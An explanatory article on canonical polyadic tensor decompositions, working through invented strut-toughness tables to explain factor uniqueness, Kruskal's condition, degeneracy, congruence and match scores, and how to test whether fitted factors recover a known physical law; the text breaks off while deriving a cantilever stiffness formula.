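# Low-rank tensor factors as interpretable features, and how to test whether they recover known physics

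## What is a low-rank tensor factor, and what would make one interpretable?

A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices. A list has one index, a matrix has two, and a set of measurements that varies with temperature, pressure and time has three. A low-rank tensor decomposition approximates a large array by a sum of a few simple terms, each consisting of one short list of numbers, called a factor, for each index. When plotted, factors often resemble patterns a scientist would recognise, such as a spectrum, a daily rhythm or the effect of making a part thicker. Psychologists, chemists, neuroscientists and engineers have all interpreted factors this way.

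Some interpretations of these factors are ambitious. In *Tensor Methods*, Pakala, Gongora and colleagues (2026) fitted such a model to data on material designs and concluded that its factors had recovered the underlying physics. Judging such a claim takes some arithmetic, most of which fits in an eight-row table.

### From a table to a tensor

Suppose an engineer prints a small structure held up by struts and can choose between two radii, two thicknesses and two twist angles, giving eight possible designs. The toughness values here are invented.

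| Radius | Thickness | Twist | Toughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| small | thin | straight | 2 |
| small | thin | twisted | 5 |
| small | thick | straight | 6 |
| small | thick | twisted | 15 |
| large | thin | straight | 4 |
| large | thin | twisted | 10 |
| large | thick | straight | 12 |
| large | thick | twisted | 30 |

The table becomes a tensor when each design variable gets its own index and each toughness value is stored at the position given by its three settings. The result is a 2 × 2 × 2 block of numbers $x_{ijk}$, where $i$ stands for the radius, $j$ for the thickness and $k$ for the twist. Each index is a mode of the tensor. For example, one of the data sets that Pakala and colleagues used describes 3D-printed "crossed barrels" by their number of struts (4 values), twist (9), radius (11) and thickness (3). That gives a four-mode tensor with 4 × 9 × 11 × 3 = 1,188 cells, 600 of which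 have measurements.

In the table of eight invented numbers, twisting the struts multiplies toughness by 2.5, thickening them multiplies it by 3, and using the larger radius doubles it, whatever the other settings. Every entry is therefore a product, $x_{ijk} = a_i b_j c_k$, of one number from each of three lists, $a = (1, 2)$ for radius, $b = (1, 3)$ for thickness and $c = (2, 5)$ for twist. The large, thick, twisted design has toughness 2 × 3 × 5 = 30, and the small, thick, straight one has 1 × 3 × 2 = 6. A block of this kind is the outer product of its three lists, and its rank is one. Each list is a factor, and the three lists together make up a component.

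If the last measurement were 40 instead of 30, twisting would still multiply toughness by 2.5 in three of the four cases, but by about 3.3 in the fourth. No single component can produce both ratios. A second component with the factors (0, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 10) restores the fit by adding 10 to the large, thick, twisted design and nothing to any other, so the new table has rank two. An engineer might read the second component as a bonus that appears only when all three settings are high.

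The general version is the canonical polyadic decomposition, or CPD. For a tensor with three modes and a model with $R$ components,

$$x_{ijk} \approx \sum_{r=1}^{R} a_{ir}\, b_{jr}\, c_{kr},$$

where $a_{ir}$ is the $i$-th entry of component $r$'s factor in the first mode. With more modes, each product simply has more terms. In the definition that Ballard and Kolda (2025), in *Tensor Decompositions for Data Science*, give, the rank of a tensor is the smallest $R$ for which the two sides are exactly equal. Noisy measurements rarely allow a small exact $R$, so people also use "rank" loosely for the number of components they chose to fit.

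Choosing the number of components is partly a matter of judgement. Computing the exact rank of a tensor is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known, and the rank can be larger than any of the tensor's dimensions. Some 2 × 2 × 2 tensors, for example, have rank three. People often add components until the error stops falling much. Ballard and Kolda do this with a fluorescence data set of 18 chemical samples, 251 emission wavelengths and 21 excitation wavelengths. One component leaves a relative error of 45.21%, two leave 13.90% and three leave 3.30%. A fourth lowers it only to 2.91%, which is a reason to stop at three.

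### Fitting the factors and predicting missing entries

To find the factors of a measured table, the analyst usually minimises the sum of squared differences between the measured entries and the model's entries. This is awkward to do in one step because the unknowns multiply one another. Alternating least squares, which Ballard and Kolda call the workhorse method, holds the factors of every mode but one fixed. The model's entries are then linear in the remaining unknowns, so ordinary regression solves for them exactly. The algorithm does this for each mode in turn and repeats the cycle until the error barely changes.

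We can do this by hand for the original eight numbers, starting with the uninformed guesses $b = (1, 1)$ and $c = (1, 1)$. The best radius factor is then the average toughness at each radius, which is 28/4 = 7 for the small one and 56/4 = 14 for the large one. With $a = (7, 14)$ and $c$ fixed, regression gives $b = (0.5, 1.5)$. With $a$ and the new $b$ fixed, it gives $c = (4/7, 10/7)$. The product for the last design is 14 × 1.5 × 10/7 = 30, which matches the original number exactly, as do the other seven products.

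One sweep is enough here because the table has rank one and no noise. Fits with several components take many sweeps and can settle on a suboptimal solution, so it is standard practice to run the fit from several random starting points and keep the result with the lowest error. The fit also has to find all $R$ components together, because the best single component is generally not part of the best pair.

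Gradient descent is the main alternative. It starts from random factors, computes the error, and adjusts every entry of every factor at once to reduce it. Pakala and colleagues fit their models this way, using a variant called Adam.

A CPD can be fitted to a table with gaps by summing the squared errors over only the measured entries. Putting the fitted factors into the CPD formula then gives a value for every other cell, which is called tensor completion. In the invented example, four measurements are enough. The small, thin, straight design has toughness 2, and changing one setting at a time gives 5, 6 and 4. These changes multiply toughness by 2.5, 3 and 2, so the predicted toughness with all three changes is 2 × 2.5 × 3 × 2 = 30.

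That prediction depends entirely on the ratios carrying over from one setting to another. If the true value is 40, the model misses a quarter of it, and the four measurements would not have revealed this. The data also cannot determine the large-radius entry of $a$ if nobody has tested a large-radius design, because that entry then has no effect on the error.

An older way to handle gaps is to fill them with guesses, fit the completed table, replace the guesses with the model's predictions and repeat. This suits tables with few gaps. For emptier ones, *Scalable Tensor Factorizations for Incomplete Data* (2010) describes a gradient method that fits only the known entries, and reports successful factorisations of noisy simulated tensors with up to 99% of the data missing. The crossed-barrel table is missing a much smaller share of its entries. Each component needs 4 + 9 + 11 + 3 = 27 numbers,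 so a four-component model has 108 numbers to estimate from at most 600 measurements.

### Order, scale and sign

The fit by hand ended with the factors (7, 14), (0.5, 1.5) and (4/7, 10/7), while the table came from (1, 2), (1, 3) and (2, 5). Both sets are correct because the fit multiplied the first factor by 7, the second by 1/2 and the third by 2/7, and 7 × 1/2 × 2/7 = 1, so every product stays the same. Any other multipliers whose product is one would work equally well. The absolute height of a factor's curve is therefore meaningless on its own, and only the ratios within the curve (here 2, 3 and 2.5) can be interpreted. Analysts usually rescale each factor to length one and collect the leftover size in a single weight per component, here about 38.1. These weights are needed to compare the importance of two components, but a plot of the rescaled curves doesn't show them.

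The order of the components is arbitrary too, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. In the two-component version of the table, the "bonus" can be component 1 or component 2. Anyone comparing two fits therefore has to match their components before measuring similarity.

Signs cause more trouble. If the factors become (−1, −2), (−1, −3) and (2, 5), the table is again unchanged because the two minus signs cancel in every product. Flipping only one factor would turn 30 into −30, so signs can change only in pairs. But the radius curve now falls from −1 to −2, so someone looking at that panel alone would think toughness decreases with radius, when it actually doubles. Ballard and Kolda regard sign as harder to resolve cleanly than order or scale. A common convention makes the largest entry of each factor positive, as far as flips in pairs allow. Requiring all factors to be non-negative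 removes the problem, and it makes sense for quantities that cannot be negative, such as concentrations.

Under fairly mild conditions, these are the only freedoms an exact CPD has, but other low-rank formats have many more. In a Tucker decomposition, every radius profile can combine with every thickness profile and every twist profile, and a small "core" array holds the weight of each combination. Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel (2025), in *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks*, describe the CPD as the special case in which the core has non-zero entries only on its diagonal. The extra flexibility of Tucker means that its factors are not unique. For example, the radius profiles (1, 0) and (0, 1), which read as "small radius" and "large radius", can be replaced by (1, 1) and (1, −1), which read as "overall level" and "difference between small and large". If the core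 is adjusted to match, every entry of the tensor stays the same, so no measurement can determine which pair is correct. A tensor train, which represents each entry as a product of small matrices with one matrix per mode, has the same problem, because inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between two neighbours leaves the product unchanged. Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, conclude that Tucker factors are "not directly interpretable" because of this non-uniqueness. In lecture slides, Kolda (2017) likewise assigns CPD to interpretation and Tucker to compression.

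### From psychology to neural networks

The mathematician Frank Hitchcock described the decomposition algebraically in 1927, but psychologists were the first to use it to find hidden causes. Their standard method, factor analysis, explains a matrix of test scores by a few underlying abilities, but infinitely many sets of factors fit the same matrix equally well. In 1944 Raymond Cattell asked which factors would be the most economical for several matrices together. Stacking the matrices produces a three-mode tensor, and the extra mode can remove the ambiguity.

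Douglas Carroll and Jih-Jie Chang and, independently, Richard Harshman turned this into a working method in 1970. Carroll and Chang called theirs CANDECOMP and, according to the Psychometric Society, used it to model how individuals differ in their judgements of similarity. Harshman's *Foundations of the PARAFAC Procedure* (1970) applied the same model to recordings of 11 people saying 8 vowels, using each vowel's pitch and three resonant frequencies as measurements. He extracted three factors that agreed with what phoneticians already believed about vowel quality. The abbreviation CP began in 2000 as a compromise between CANDECOMP and PARAFAC, and only later came to stand for "canonical polyadic".

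Chemists had a particularly good reason to adopt PARAFAC. In a history of the subject, Eigenvector (2020), a company that makes software for chemical data analysis, points out that the formula has the same form as the signals from fluorescence and from gas chromatography with mass spectrometry. The multiplication in the formula comes from the physics of those instruments, whereas most other applications assume it for convenience, which greatly affects what a factor can mean. Machine learning researchers took up tensor methods later. Sidiropoulos, De Lathauwer and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Tensor Decomposition for Signal Processing and Machine Learning* that tensors had only recently become ubiquitous in data analysis, and Tarasov and colleagues now survey their use in every stage of a language model's life cycle.

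### What gets decomposed

"The factors" can therefore come from decomposing quite different objects. Often the object is a table of data, like the fluorescence measurements, and the factors summarise those measurements. The only model is then the decomposition itself.

Pakala and colleagues use the CPD as a surrogate model, a predictor used in place of experiments or simulations because it takes fewer resources to run. They fit it to tested designs and use it to predict the rest, so the factors are the predictor's own parameters and there is no separate black box to explain. Even so, a single curve can mislead. If one component's contribution rises from 1 to 2 as the radius grows while another's drops from 5 to 1, the predicted toughness falls from 6 to 3, but a reader who looks only at the first curve will expect it to rise.

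The object can also be part of a trained neural network, either its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input). The decomposition then describes an existing network, usually approximately. Some layers can be represented exactly by a tensor. Tarasov and colleagues discuss bilinear layers, a simplified type whose whole computation is given by a single three-mode tensor of weights, though a low-rank approximation of that tensor can still lose information. A tensor of activations gives less information about the network, since it records only the responses to the inputs the researcher chose. The survey also warns that factors of such tensors do not automatically correspond to topics, grammatical roles or other meaningful variables. Much of the work on low-rank weights aims at compression, which does not require interpretable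 factors.

### Readable, faithful, true of the world

People who call a factor "interpretable" may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that the factor is readable, so someone who knows the field can recognize and name its curve. A stronger claim is that the factor is faithful, meaning that it matches what the model computes. The strongest is that the factor is true of the world, so its curve corresponds to a cause, substance or law that exists independently of the model.

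Readability, faithfulness and truth require different evidence. A plot and an expert's reading of it are enough to show that a factor is readable. Showing that factors are faithful requires comparing them with the model, for example by checking how much of its output they reproduce. Showing that they are true requires evidence from outside both the factors and the model, such as a known ingredient, an independent measurement or a new experiment. If a surrogate is built from a CPD, its factors are almost automatically faithful to it, provided the reader takes all the components together. This isn't evidence that they are true, because a model can compute exactly what its factors show and still be wrong about the world.

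In 1970, Harshman similarly distinguished "descriptive" factors, which summarise data conveniently, from "explanatory" ones, which estimate the real influences behind the data. His example was intelligence. One account has a single general ability plus many specific skills, and another has a set of correlated basic abilities. Both fit the same matrix of test scores equally well, but they predict different patterns of impairment after brain damage or under drugs, so they cannot both be right as explanations. He also argued that finding the same factors in study after study does not prove that they are explanatory, since a method that consistently distorts the real structure will keep producing the same distorted factors.

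Ballard and Kolda give an example of a factor that is easy to read but misrepresents the world. They decomposed counts of crimes reported in Chicago in 2019, arranged by day, hour, community area and type of crime, into seven components. Most make immediate sense. One consists mainly of thefts on busy afternoons in the tourist districts, with a peak in early August around the dates of a large music festival. The seventh is just as easy to read. It consists mainly of "deceptive practice" across the whole city, with a large peak on January 1 and smaller ones at the start of each month. Its top hours are noon, midnight and 9 a.m.

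This component may reflect how fraud is recorded in Chicago's police reports rather than when it happens. Ballard and Kolda suggest that because these crimes often have no obvious starting time, whoever fills in the report enters the first of the month or year and an arbitrary hour. The factors would look the same if fraud really did cluster at those times, so distinguishing the two explanations would require data outside the tensor, such as the dates on the victims' bank statements.

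## Are the factors unique, and would a second fit find them again?

Interpreting a factor has little value if a second analyst could fit the same data equally well with a different one. This can happen because the data allow several sets of factors, or because the fitting procedure stops at a different one each time it runs. Mathematicians have largely worked out when exact data allow only one set. With noisy data the analyst has to check, and every common check can miss a problem.

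### Two modes leave the factors free

Suppose an engineer tests only straight designs and gets these invented toughness values, with the two radii as rows and the two thicknesses as columns:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}4&5\\5&4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

These factors suggest one mechanism that favours large, thin struts and another that favours small, thick ones. But the same four numbers also equal

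$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}4&5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&4\end{pmatrix},$$

which looks like a separate mechanism for each radius, and

$$4.5\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}-0.5\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix},$$

which looks like a general level plus a correction for the combination of sizes. Every version is exact, so no measurement of $M$ can favour one over another. Requiring non-negative factors would rule out only the version with minus signs.

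A low-rank matrix $M$ can be factored in infinitely many ways. If the columns of $A$ and $B$ hold the factors, so that $M = AB^\top$, then replacing $A$ with $AG$ and $B$ with $BG^{-\top}$ gives the same $M$ for any invertible matrix $G$. *Scalable Tensor Factorizations for Incomplete Data* points out that penalising large entries can fix the scale of the factors but still leaves them free to rotate.

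### What a third mode adds

Now the engineer twists the same four designs. Suppose twisting triples the "large, thin" component and leaves the "small, thick" one alone. The new measurements are

$$M'=3\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}8&7\\13&8\end{pmatrix}.$$

A CPD has to fit both tables with the same radius and thickness factors, changing just the weight of each component. Only the original pair does this. One mechanism per radius fails because the top row of the second table would have to be a multiple of (4, 5), and (8, 7) isn't. A general level plus a correction fails because it always gives equal numbers in the top right and bottom left corners, and in the second table they are 7 and 13.

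Some algebra shows that no other pair could do it either. If $M = AD B^\top$ and $M' = AD'B^\top$, where $D$ and $D'$ are diagonal matrices of weights, then

$$M'M^{-1} = A\,(D'D^{-1})\,A^{-1}.$$

The columns of $A$ are therefore eigenvectors of $M'M^{-1}$, vectors that this matrix stretches without turning. In the example, the eigenvectors are (1, 2) and (2, 1), with stretches of 3 and 1. When the stretches differ, the eigenvectors are fixed except for their length, so the data alone determine the radius factors.

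If twisting had doubled both components instead, $M'$ would be $2M$, every vector would be an eigenvector, and all the freedom would return. A third mode helps only if the components respond to it differently. In chemistry, Murphy, Stedmon and colleagues (2013) give a practical version of this rule in *Fluorescence spectroscopy and multi-way techniques. PARAFAC*, a tutorial on decomposing fluorescence measurements. One of the method's assumptions is that no two substances have identical spectra or rise and fall in perfect step across the samples.

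### Kruskal's condition

Joseph Kruskal found a general test for uniqueness. It uses the k-rank of a set of vectors, which is the largest number $k$ such that every $k$ of them are linearly independent. This is stricter than ordinary rank, which requires only one independent subset of that size. For example, the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 2, 0) have rank two but k-rank one, because the last two are proportional.

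Take a CPD with $R$ components, and let $k_A$, $k_B$ and $k_C$ be the k-ranks of its factors in the three modes. The decomposition is unique, apart from order and scale, if

$$k_A+k_B+k_C \ge 2R+2.$$

With three components the right-hand side is 8. If all the factors in each mode are linearly independent, the k-ranks are 3, 3 and 3, which sum to 9, so the condition holds. If two components have proportional factors in the third mode, the k-ranks are 3, 3 and 1, which sum to 7, so it fails. The factors really are ambiguous in this case, because the two components share a profile in the third mode. Their sum is an ordinary matrix multiplied by that profile, and the matrix can be split in infinitely many ways, like $M$ above. An analyst could still interpret the remaining component if its third-mode profile is different.

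*A generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (Lovitz and Petrov, 2021) gives the uniqueness condition for any number of modes. With four modes and $R$ components, the k-ranks must sum to at least $2R+3$, which is 11 for a four-component model. The crossed-barrel data have modes with 4, 9, 11 and 3 values, so the k-ranks of such a model can be as high as 4, 4, 4 and 3, which sum to 15. The sum can therefore fall 4 below its maximum and still meet the condition, although fits to these data still vary from run to run.

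A decomposition can be unique even if it fails Kruskal's condition. Rhodes (2009), in *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition*, notes that the condition is sufficient but in general not necessary, and Lovitz and Petrov's criterion certifies some decompositions that fail it. For a 10 × 10 × 10 tensor, Kruskal's condition can certify at most 14 components, while a newer result that Borsoi and colleagues review gives uniqueness for up to 34, for all factors except a set of measure zero. However, factors that come from a physical law are not drawn at random and may well fall in that set. For instance, a law that adds its effects instead of multiplying them can produce proportional factors.

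A bigger limitation is that Kruskal's theorem concerns exact decompositions of complete tables. Proportional factors break the condition, but factors that are only nearly proportional pass it, and very small errors can then undo the result. Suppose twisting had multiplied the "large, thin" component by 1.1 instead of 3. The twisted table would be

$$\begin{pmatrix}4.2&5.1\\5.4&4.2\end{pmatrix}.$$

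Kruskal's condition holds, so the factors are unique. But if measurement errors of about 3% change both 5.1 and 5.4 to 5.25, the table becomes exactly 1.05 times $M$, and the factors can again be almost anything. Robust versions of the theorem cover tensors known only approximately, but they also require the factors to be clearly distinct.

Simulations can make factors look easier to recover than they are. The successful recoveries from sparse data in *Scalable Tensor Factorizations* used random factors, which are linearly independent with probability one when there are far fewer components than values in each mode. Even with 95% of a 50 × 40 × 30 tensor missing, 3,000 entries remained to determine about 600 free parameters for five components. Real profiles, such as strength against thickness, are often all smooth and rising, which makes them much harder to tell apart.

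### When there is no best fit

If the factors meet Kruskal's condition, no smaller set can reproduce the tensor exactly, so the number of factors is also the tensor's rank. This is useful because the rank is otherwise very hard to compute. With noisy data, though, the analyst looks for the best approximation with fewer components than the exact rank, and sometimes no best approximation exists.

de Silva and Lim, in *Tensor Rank and the Ill-Posedness of the Best Low-Rank Approximation Problem*, give an explicit example. In the engineer's terms, imagine that toughness is 1 for designs with exactly one high setting and 0 for the other five designs. This table has rank three. Now try to fit it with two components:

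$$n\begin{pmatrix}1\\1/n\end{pmatrix}\circ\begin{pmatrix}1\\1/n\end{pmatrix}\circ\begin{pmatrix}1\\1/n\end{pmatrix}-n\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\circ\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\circ\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},$$

where $\circ$ is the outer product. For the design with every setting low, the two terms give $n - n = 0$. Designs with one high setting get exactly 1, those with two get $1/n$, and the design with three gets $1/n^2$. The relative error is about 10% when $n = 10$ and 1% when $n = 100$. It can get as close to zero as we like but never reaches it, so every fit has a better one with larger components.

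This is called degeneracy, and it makes the factors misleading. At $n = 100$, both components have factors that are almost entirely "low setting". Each contributes about 100 in magnitude to the predicted toughness of the design with every setting low, where the measured toughness is 0. The components are large only because they cancel, but a reader of the plots would conclude that two strong, opposing mechanisms act on that design. A warning sign is a pair of components with nearly the same profiles, opposite signs and weights that keep growing as the fit continues.

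De Silva and Lim prove that for three-mode tensors of any size from 2 × 2 × 2 upwards, the tensors with no best two-component approximation fill a region of positive volume, so a randomly chosen tensor has a nonzero chance of being one. They include every real 2 × 2 × 2 tensor of rank three. A matrix always has a best approximation with any given number of components, and a tensor always has a best one-component approximation.

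Taveira Blomenhofer and Lovitz (2026), in *Border rank=rank for Kruskal tensors and a Kruskal's theorem for skew decompositions*, show that, unlike the rank-three table above, a tensor whose factors pass Kruskal's condition cannot be approximated arbitrarily well with fewer components. This holds even if the k-ranks sum to one less than the condition requires. But the theorem applies to the exact tensor, and an analyst has only a noisy copy.

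Even when a best fit exists, the algorithm may stop at a local minimum, where no small change to the factors lowers the error but a quite different set of factors would. Murphy and colleagues warn that this risk is greater with difficult data or many components.

### What constraints add

Analysts often stabilise a fit by restricting the factors. Requiring non-negative entries rules out the kind of degeneracy just described, because non-negative components cannot cancel one another and so cannot grow much larger than the data.

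The restriction suits quantities that cannot be negative. Pellegrinelli, Galgano and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Analysis for Lipid Transport*, applied it to concentrations of fats in different parts of a cell. Chemists apply it to fluorescence spectra, and sometimes also allow each spectrum only one peak.

Non-negativity makes less sense for toughness. Toughness is never negative, but one mechanism can reduce what another provides, for instance when a stiff design turns brittle and shatters. A non-negative model can't represent that loss directly, so it has to add toughness to all the other designs instead. The resulting factors may look sensible but show a gain in those designs rather than a loss in the brittle ones.

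Smoothness constraints penalise jumps between neighbouring values. They help with sparse data because each measurement also provides information about neighbouring settings. Pakala and colleagues tried a version called CPD-S, which smooths some of the factors. Smoothing assumes that neighbouring settings behave alike, which is reasonable for radius but meaningless for a list of polymers in no particular order. It will also blur a real threshold, such as the thickness at which a strut stops buckling. Because the analyst imposed the smoothness, the smoothness of the resulting curves is not evidence about the material.

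Murphy and colleagues recommend constraints for noisy data, but caution that constraints can hide problems that need a different solution. A sensible precaution is to fit the model with and without the constraint and check which features of the factors appear in both fits.

### Measuring whether two fits agree

To compare two fits, the analyst needs a number for how similar two factors are. The usual choice is the cosine of the angle between them,

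$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{\sum_i u_iv_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}},$$

which psychologists know as Tucker's congruence coefficient. It ignores scale, as it should. By convention, a value from 0.85 to 0.94 indicates fair similarity, and anything above 0.95 means that the factors count as the same.

The convention is based on how similar factors looked to practising factor analysts. *A Modified Tucker's Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching* (Lovik et al., 2020) describes the proposed cut-offs, which range from 0.80 to 0.95, as mostly rules of thumb. It adds that significance tests are of limited use, because values below 0.80 are often significant even for factors known to differ.

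For short, positive factors, a cosine of 0.95 is a very weak standard. A profile that doubles over three settings, (2, 3, 4), describes a strong effect and a flat one, (1, 1, 1), describes none, yet their cosine is 0.965. Even (2, 3, 4) and its reverse, (4, 3, 2), have a cosine of 0.86, which counts as fair similarity. The cosine, unlike a correlation, doesn't subtract the average first, so the shared positive level dominates. Subtracting each profile's mean before comparing shapes would expose the difference.

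The factor match score, or FMS, extends the cosine to whole decompositions. For each pair of matched components, it multiplies the cosines from all the modes. It then averages these products over the components, using whichever matching gives the highest result:

$$\text{FMS}=\max_{\sigma}\ \frac1R\sum_{r=1}^{R}\ \prod_{m=1}^{M}\left|\cos\!\left(u^{(m)}_r,\,v^{(m)}_{\sigma(r)}\right)\right|.$$

Here $M$ is the number of modes, and $\sigma$ runs over all ways of pairing the components of one fit with those of the other. A perfect match scores 1. The version in *Scalable Tensor Factorizations* also lowers the score when matched components have different weights. Pakala and colleagues' printed formula omits the division by $R$, so two identical four-component fits would score 4. Since they also call 1 a perfect match, their reported scores are presumably averages.

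Because the score multiplies cosines, it falls as modes are added. If every matched pair of factors has a cosine of 0.95, the FMS is 0.86 with three modes and 0.77 with five. Scores from tensors with different numbers of modes are therefore not comparable, and a middling score can conceal a single badly matched mode. The score also uses the absolute values of the cosines, so a component that adds to toughness perfectly matches one that subtracts the same amount.

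### Random factors don't score zero

Unrelated factors can easily reach an FMS of 0.3, so that score doesn't by itself show agreement. Suppose we fill two long vectors with independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average product of two such numbers is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and the average square is 1/3. The cosine between the vectors is therefore close to (1/4)/(1/3) = 0.75.

Multiplying the average cosine of 0.75 across the modes gives about 0.42 for three modes, 0.32 for four and 0.24 for five. The FMS uses the best of all possible pairings, which raises the chance level further. Short modes also raise it, because the average cosine for vectors with only two entries is about 0.84 instead of 0.75. Smooth random curves would also tend to resemble one another more than jagged ones.

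If the entries can be positive or negative with equal probability, long random vectors have a cosine near zero, and the product of the cosines is also near zero. The chance level of the FMS therefore depends on the number of modes, their lengths, the number of components and the constraints. It can be estimated by generating many pairs of random factor sets with the same dimensions and constraints as the fitted ones and scoring them in the same way. In psychology, *The Distribution of Chance Congruence Coefficients from Simulated Data* (Korth and Tucker, 1975) used simulations to find out how large the congruence coefficient gets when factors match only by chance.

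Good performance on another task doesn't show that the factors have a high FMS. Roald, Bhinge and colleagues (2019), in *Tracing Network Evolution Using the PARAFAC2 Model*, simulated brain networks that grow, shrink or move over time, which a CPD cannot represent because it assumes fixed profiles. They fitted a CPD with the correct number of components and several random starts. In one noise-free set-up, it explained 80.7% of the data, and its factors sorted the simulated subjects into the right groups with 82% accuracy. But its FMS against the true factors, computed separately for each mode, was only 0.52 for the subjects and 0.54 for the networks. When the networks changed at random, the network score dropped to 0.01, but accuracy was still about 78%. The groups differed along several components, so any factor that carried some information was enough to separate them.

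### Repeated starts and split halves

Analysts run the fit from several random starting points to find the lowest error, and comparing those runs is also the simplest check for uniqueness. Runs that end with a higher error have stopped at local minima and can be ignored. But if several runs reach the same lowest error with clearly different factors, the data don't determine the factors, and more computing won't change that.

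Pakala and colleagues averaged the FMS over all pairs of ten runs for each data set, so a low average could mean either poor optimisation or real ambiguity. Comparing only the runs with the lowest error would help to separate the two.

Repeated starts cannot reveal a problem with the data, because every run uses the same measurements. Split-half analysis, which Harshman proposed, fits separate models to two halves of the data. In fluorescence work, the analyst divides the samples and checks whether both halves produce the same spectra. Murphy and colleagues describe a version that splits the samples into four groups, pairs the groups to form six different halves, and makes three comparisons.

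How the analyst divides the samples matters a great deal. Murphy and colleagues tried two ways of dividing 224 water samples collected from San Francisco Bay on four cruises between February and October 2006. When they assigned samples to the halves alternately, six components matched closely. When they kept each cruise together, the match was somewhat worse but more informative, because it was reasonably strong evidence that the main components did not change with the seasons. Two random halves of similar samples can easily produce the same wrong solution, as the tutorial warns, and so can two halves that share repeated measurements of the same sample.

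A table of designs is harder to split. In the crossed-barrel data, no mode just lists samples, because every mode is a design variable whose profile the analyst wants to interpret. Leaving out half of the radii would leave half of the radius profile unknown. The analyst can instead split the 600 measured cells, but each half then has only 300 measurements to fit the 108 numbers in a four-component model. The two fits might disagree only because each had too little data.

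### How many components?

All these comparisons assume a number of components, and the wrong number can make good data look bad or bad data look good. Murphy and colleagues explain that with too few components, one factor may blend the signals of several substances. With too many, two factors may share the signal of a single substance, often with some noise mixed in. A blended factor can be very stable, so reproducibility alone won't reveal the problem.

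Core consistency is a check designed for this problem. It keeps the fitted factors but uses them in a Tucker decomposition, and computes the core $G$ that fits the data best. If the CPD is appropriate, the core should have ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Papalexakis (2015), in *Automatic Unsupervised Tensor Mining with Quality Assessment*, gives the formula as

$$c=100\left(1-\frac{\sum_{i,j,k}(G_{ijk}-I_{ijk})^2}{R}\right),$$

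where $I$ is the ideal core. Suppose that a two-component model has a perfect diagonal but two of the other entries are 0.5. The squared deviations add up to 0.5, and the core consistency is 75. Values below 50 traditionally suggest a problem, and the score can also be negative. The analyst increases the number of components until it collapses, and keeps the last model before that.

A one-component model always has a core consistency of 100, however badly it fits, because its core has only one entry. With real mixtures, the check can also be too strict. Murphy and colleagues report that models of natural organic matter with five or more components often have low or even negative scores despite other strong signs that they capture real chemistry. They add that the published models with high scores tend to have only two to four components, and many have odd-looking spectra. Halberg, Bevilacqua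 and Rinnan (2023) address the same concern for food and drink, which contain many fluorescent compounds, in *Is core consistency a too conservative diagnostic?* The cut-off also depends strongly on the field; for sparse data, Papalexakis accepts scores as low as 20.

Consensus methods choose the number of components by looking for patterns that recur across repeated fits. Pellegrinelli and colleagues ran 15 random starts for each candidate number, removed outlying factors, grouped the rest into clusters and started a final fit from the cluster medians. They judged each number by how much variance the fit explained, how reproducible the factors were across runs and how well separated the clusters were. One weakness is that removing outliers discards evidence of disagreement, which makes the runs look more consistent than they are.

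The analysts' measures supported two components, but they chose three to get finer detail and also published the results for two and four. This is a reasonable way to explore data, and it lets readers see which results depend on the number of components. But the third component is there partly because the analysts wanted more detail, which matters if someone later wants to call it a mechanism.

Predictive accuracy often cannot settle the number of components either. On one of their data sets, simulated lattice structures, Pakala and colleagues found that a range of models with between 3 and 24 components all had an $R^2$ above 0.95. Any of these models would do for prediction, but their accuracy doesn't show how many mechanisms there are. The fit finds all the components together, so changing their number can change each one, and a 24-component model need not contain the components of the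 three-component model.

### Reproducible and still wrong

Harshman's warning about methods that consistently distort the real structure applies to all these checks, because none of them tests whether the model has the right form. In the eight-design table whose last entry is 40, twisting multiplies toughness by 2.5 in three comparisons and by about 3.3 in the fourth. In the best one-component fit, the twist factor rises by a multiple of 3.14. Repeated starts give the same number, and the core consistency is 100 by definition, even though the fit has averaged two different effects into one that appears in none of the four comparisons.

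Measurement can cause the same problem on a larger scale. In fluorescence work, a water sample absorbs some of the light entering and leaving it, most strongly at short wavelengths. The shape of the measured emission spectrum then depends on the wavelength of the incoming light, which breaks the product form that a CPD assumes. Murphy and colleagues mention a survey of 554 Swedish lakes in which more than 97% needed correction for this effect at 250 nanometres. An analyst who skipped the correction could split the lakes at random and find nearly identical spectra in both halves, with a congruence above 0.95, even though those spectra matched no real substance.

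## What factors should a known physical law produce?

Reproducible factors can still be wrong, so we have to compare a fit with something outside it to test whether it has recovered a law. When we know the law, we can derive its factors before fitting anything. The derivation shows what the curves should look like and how many components to expect. It can also show that no fit could recover the curves because the data don't determine them.

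*Tensor network approaches for learning non-linear dynamical laws* (Goeßmann, Götte and colleagues, 2020) calls a function separable if it is a product of functions of one variable each. A function's separation rank is the smallest number of separable functions that add up to it. A table of values from a function with separation rank $R$ has rank at most $R$, so a separable law gives a table of rank one.

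### A law that multiplies

A cantilever is a beam clamped at one end, like a diving board. Its stiffness $k$ is the force needed to push the free end down by one unit of distance. For a rectangular beam of width $w$, height $h$ and length $L$,

$$k=\frac{E\,w\,h^3}{4L^3},$$

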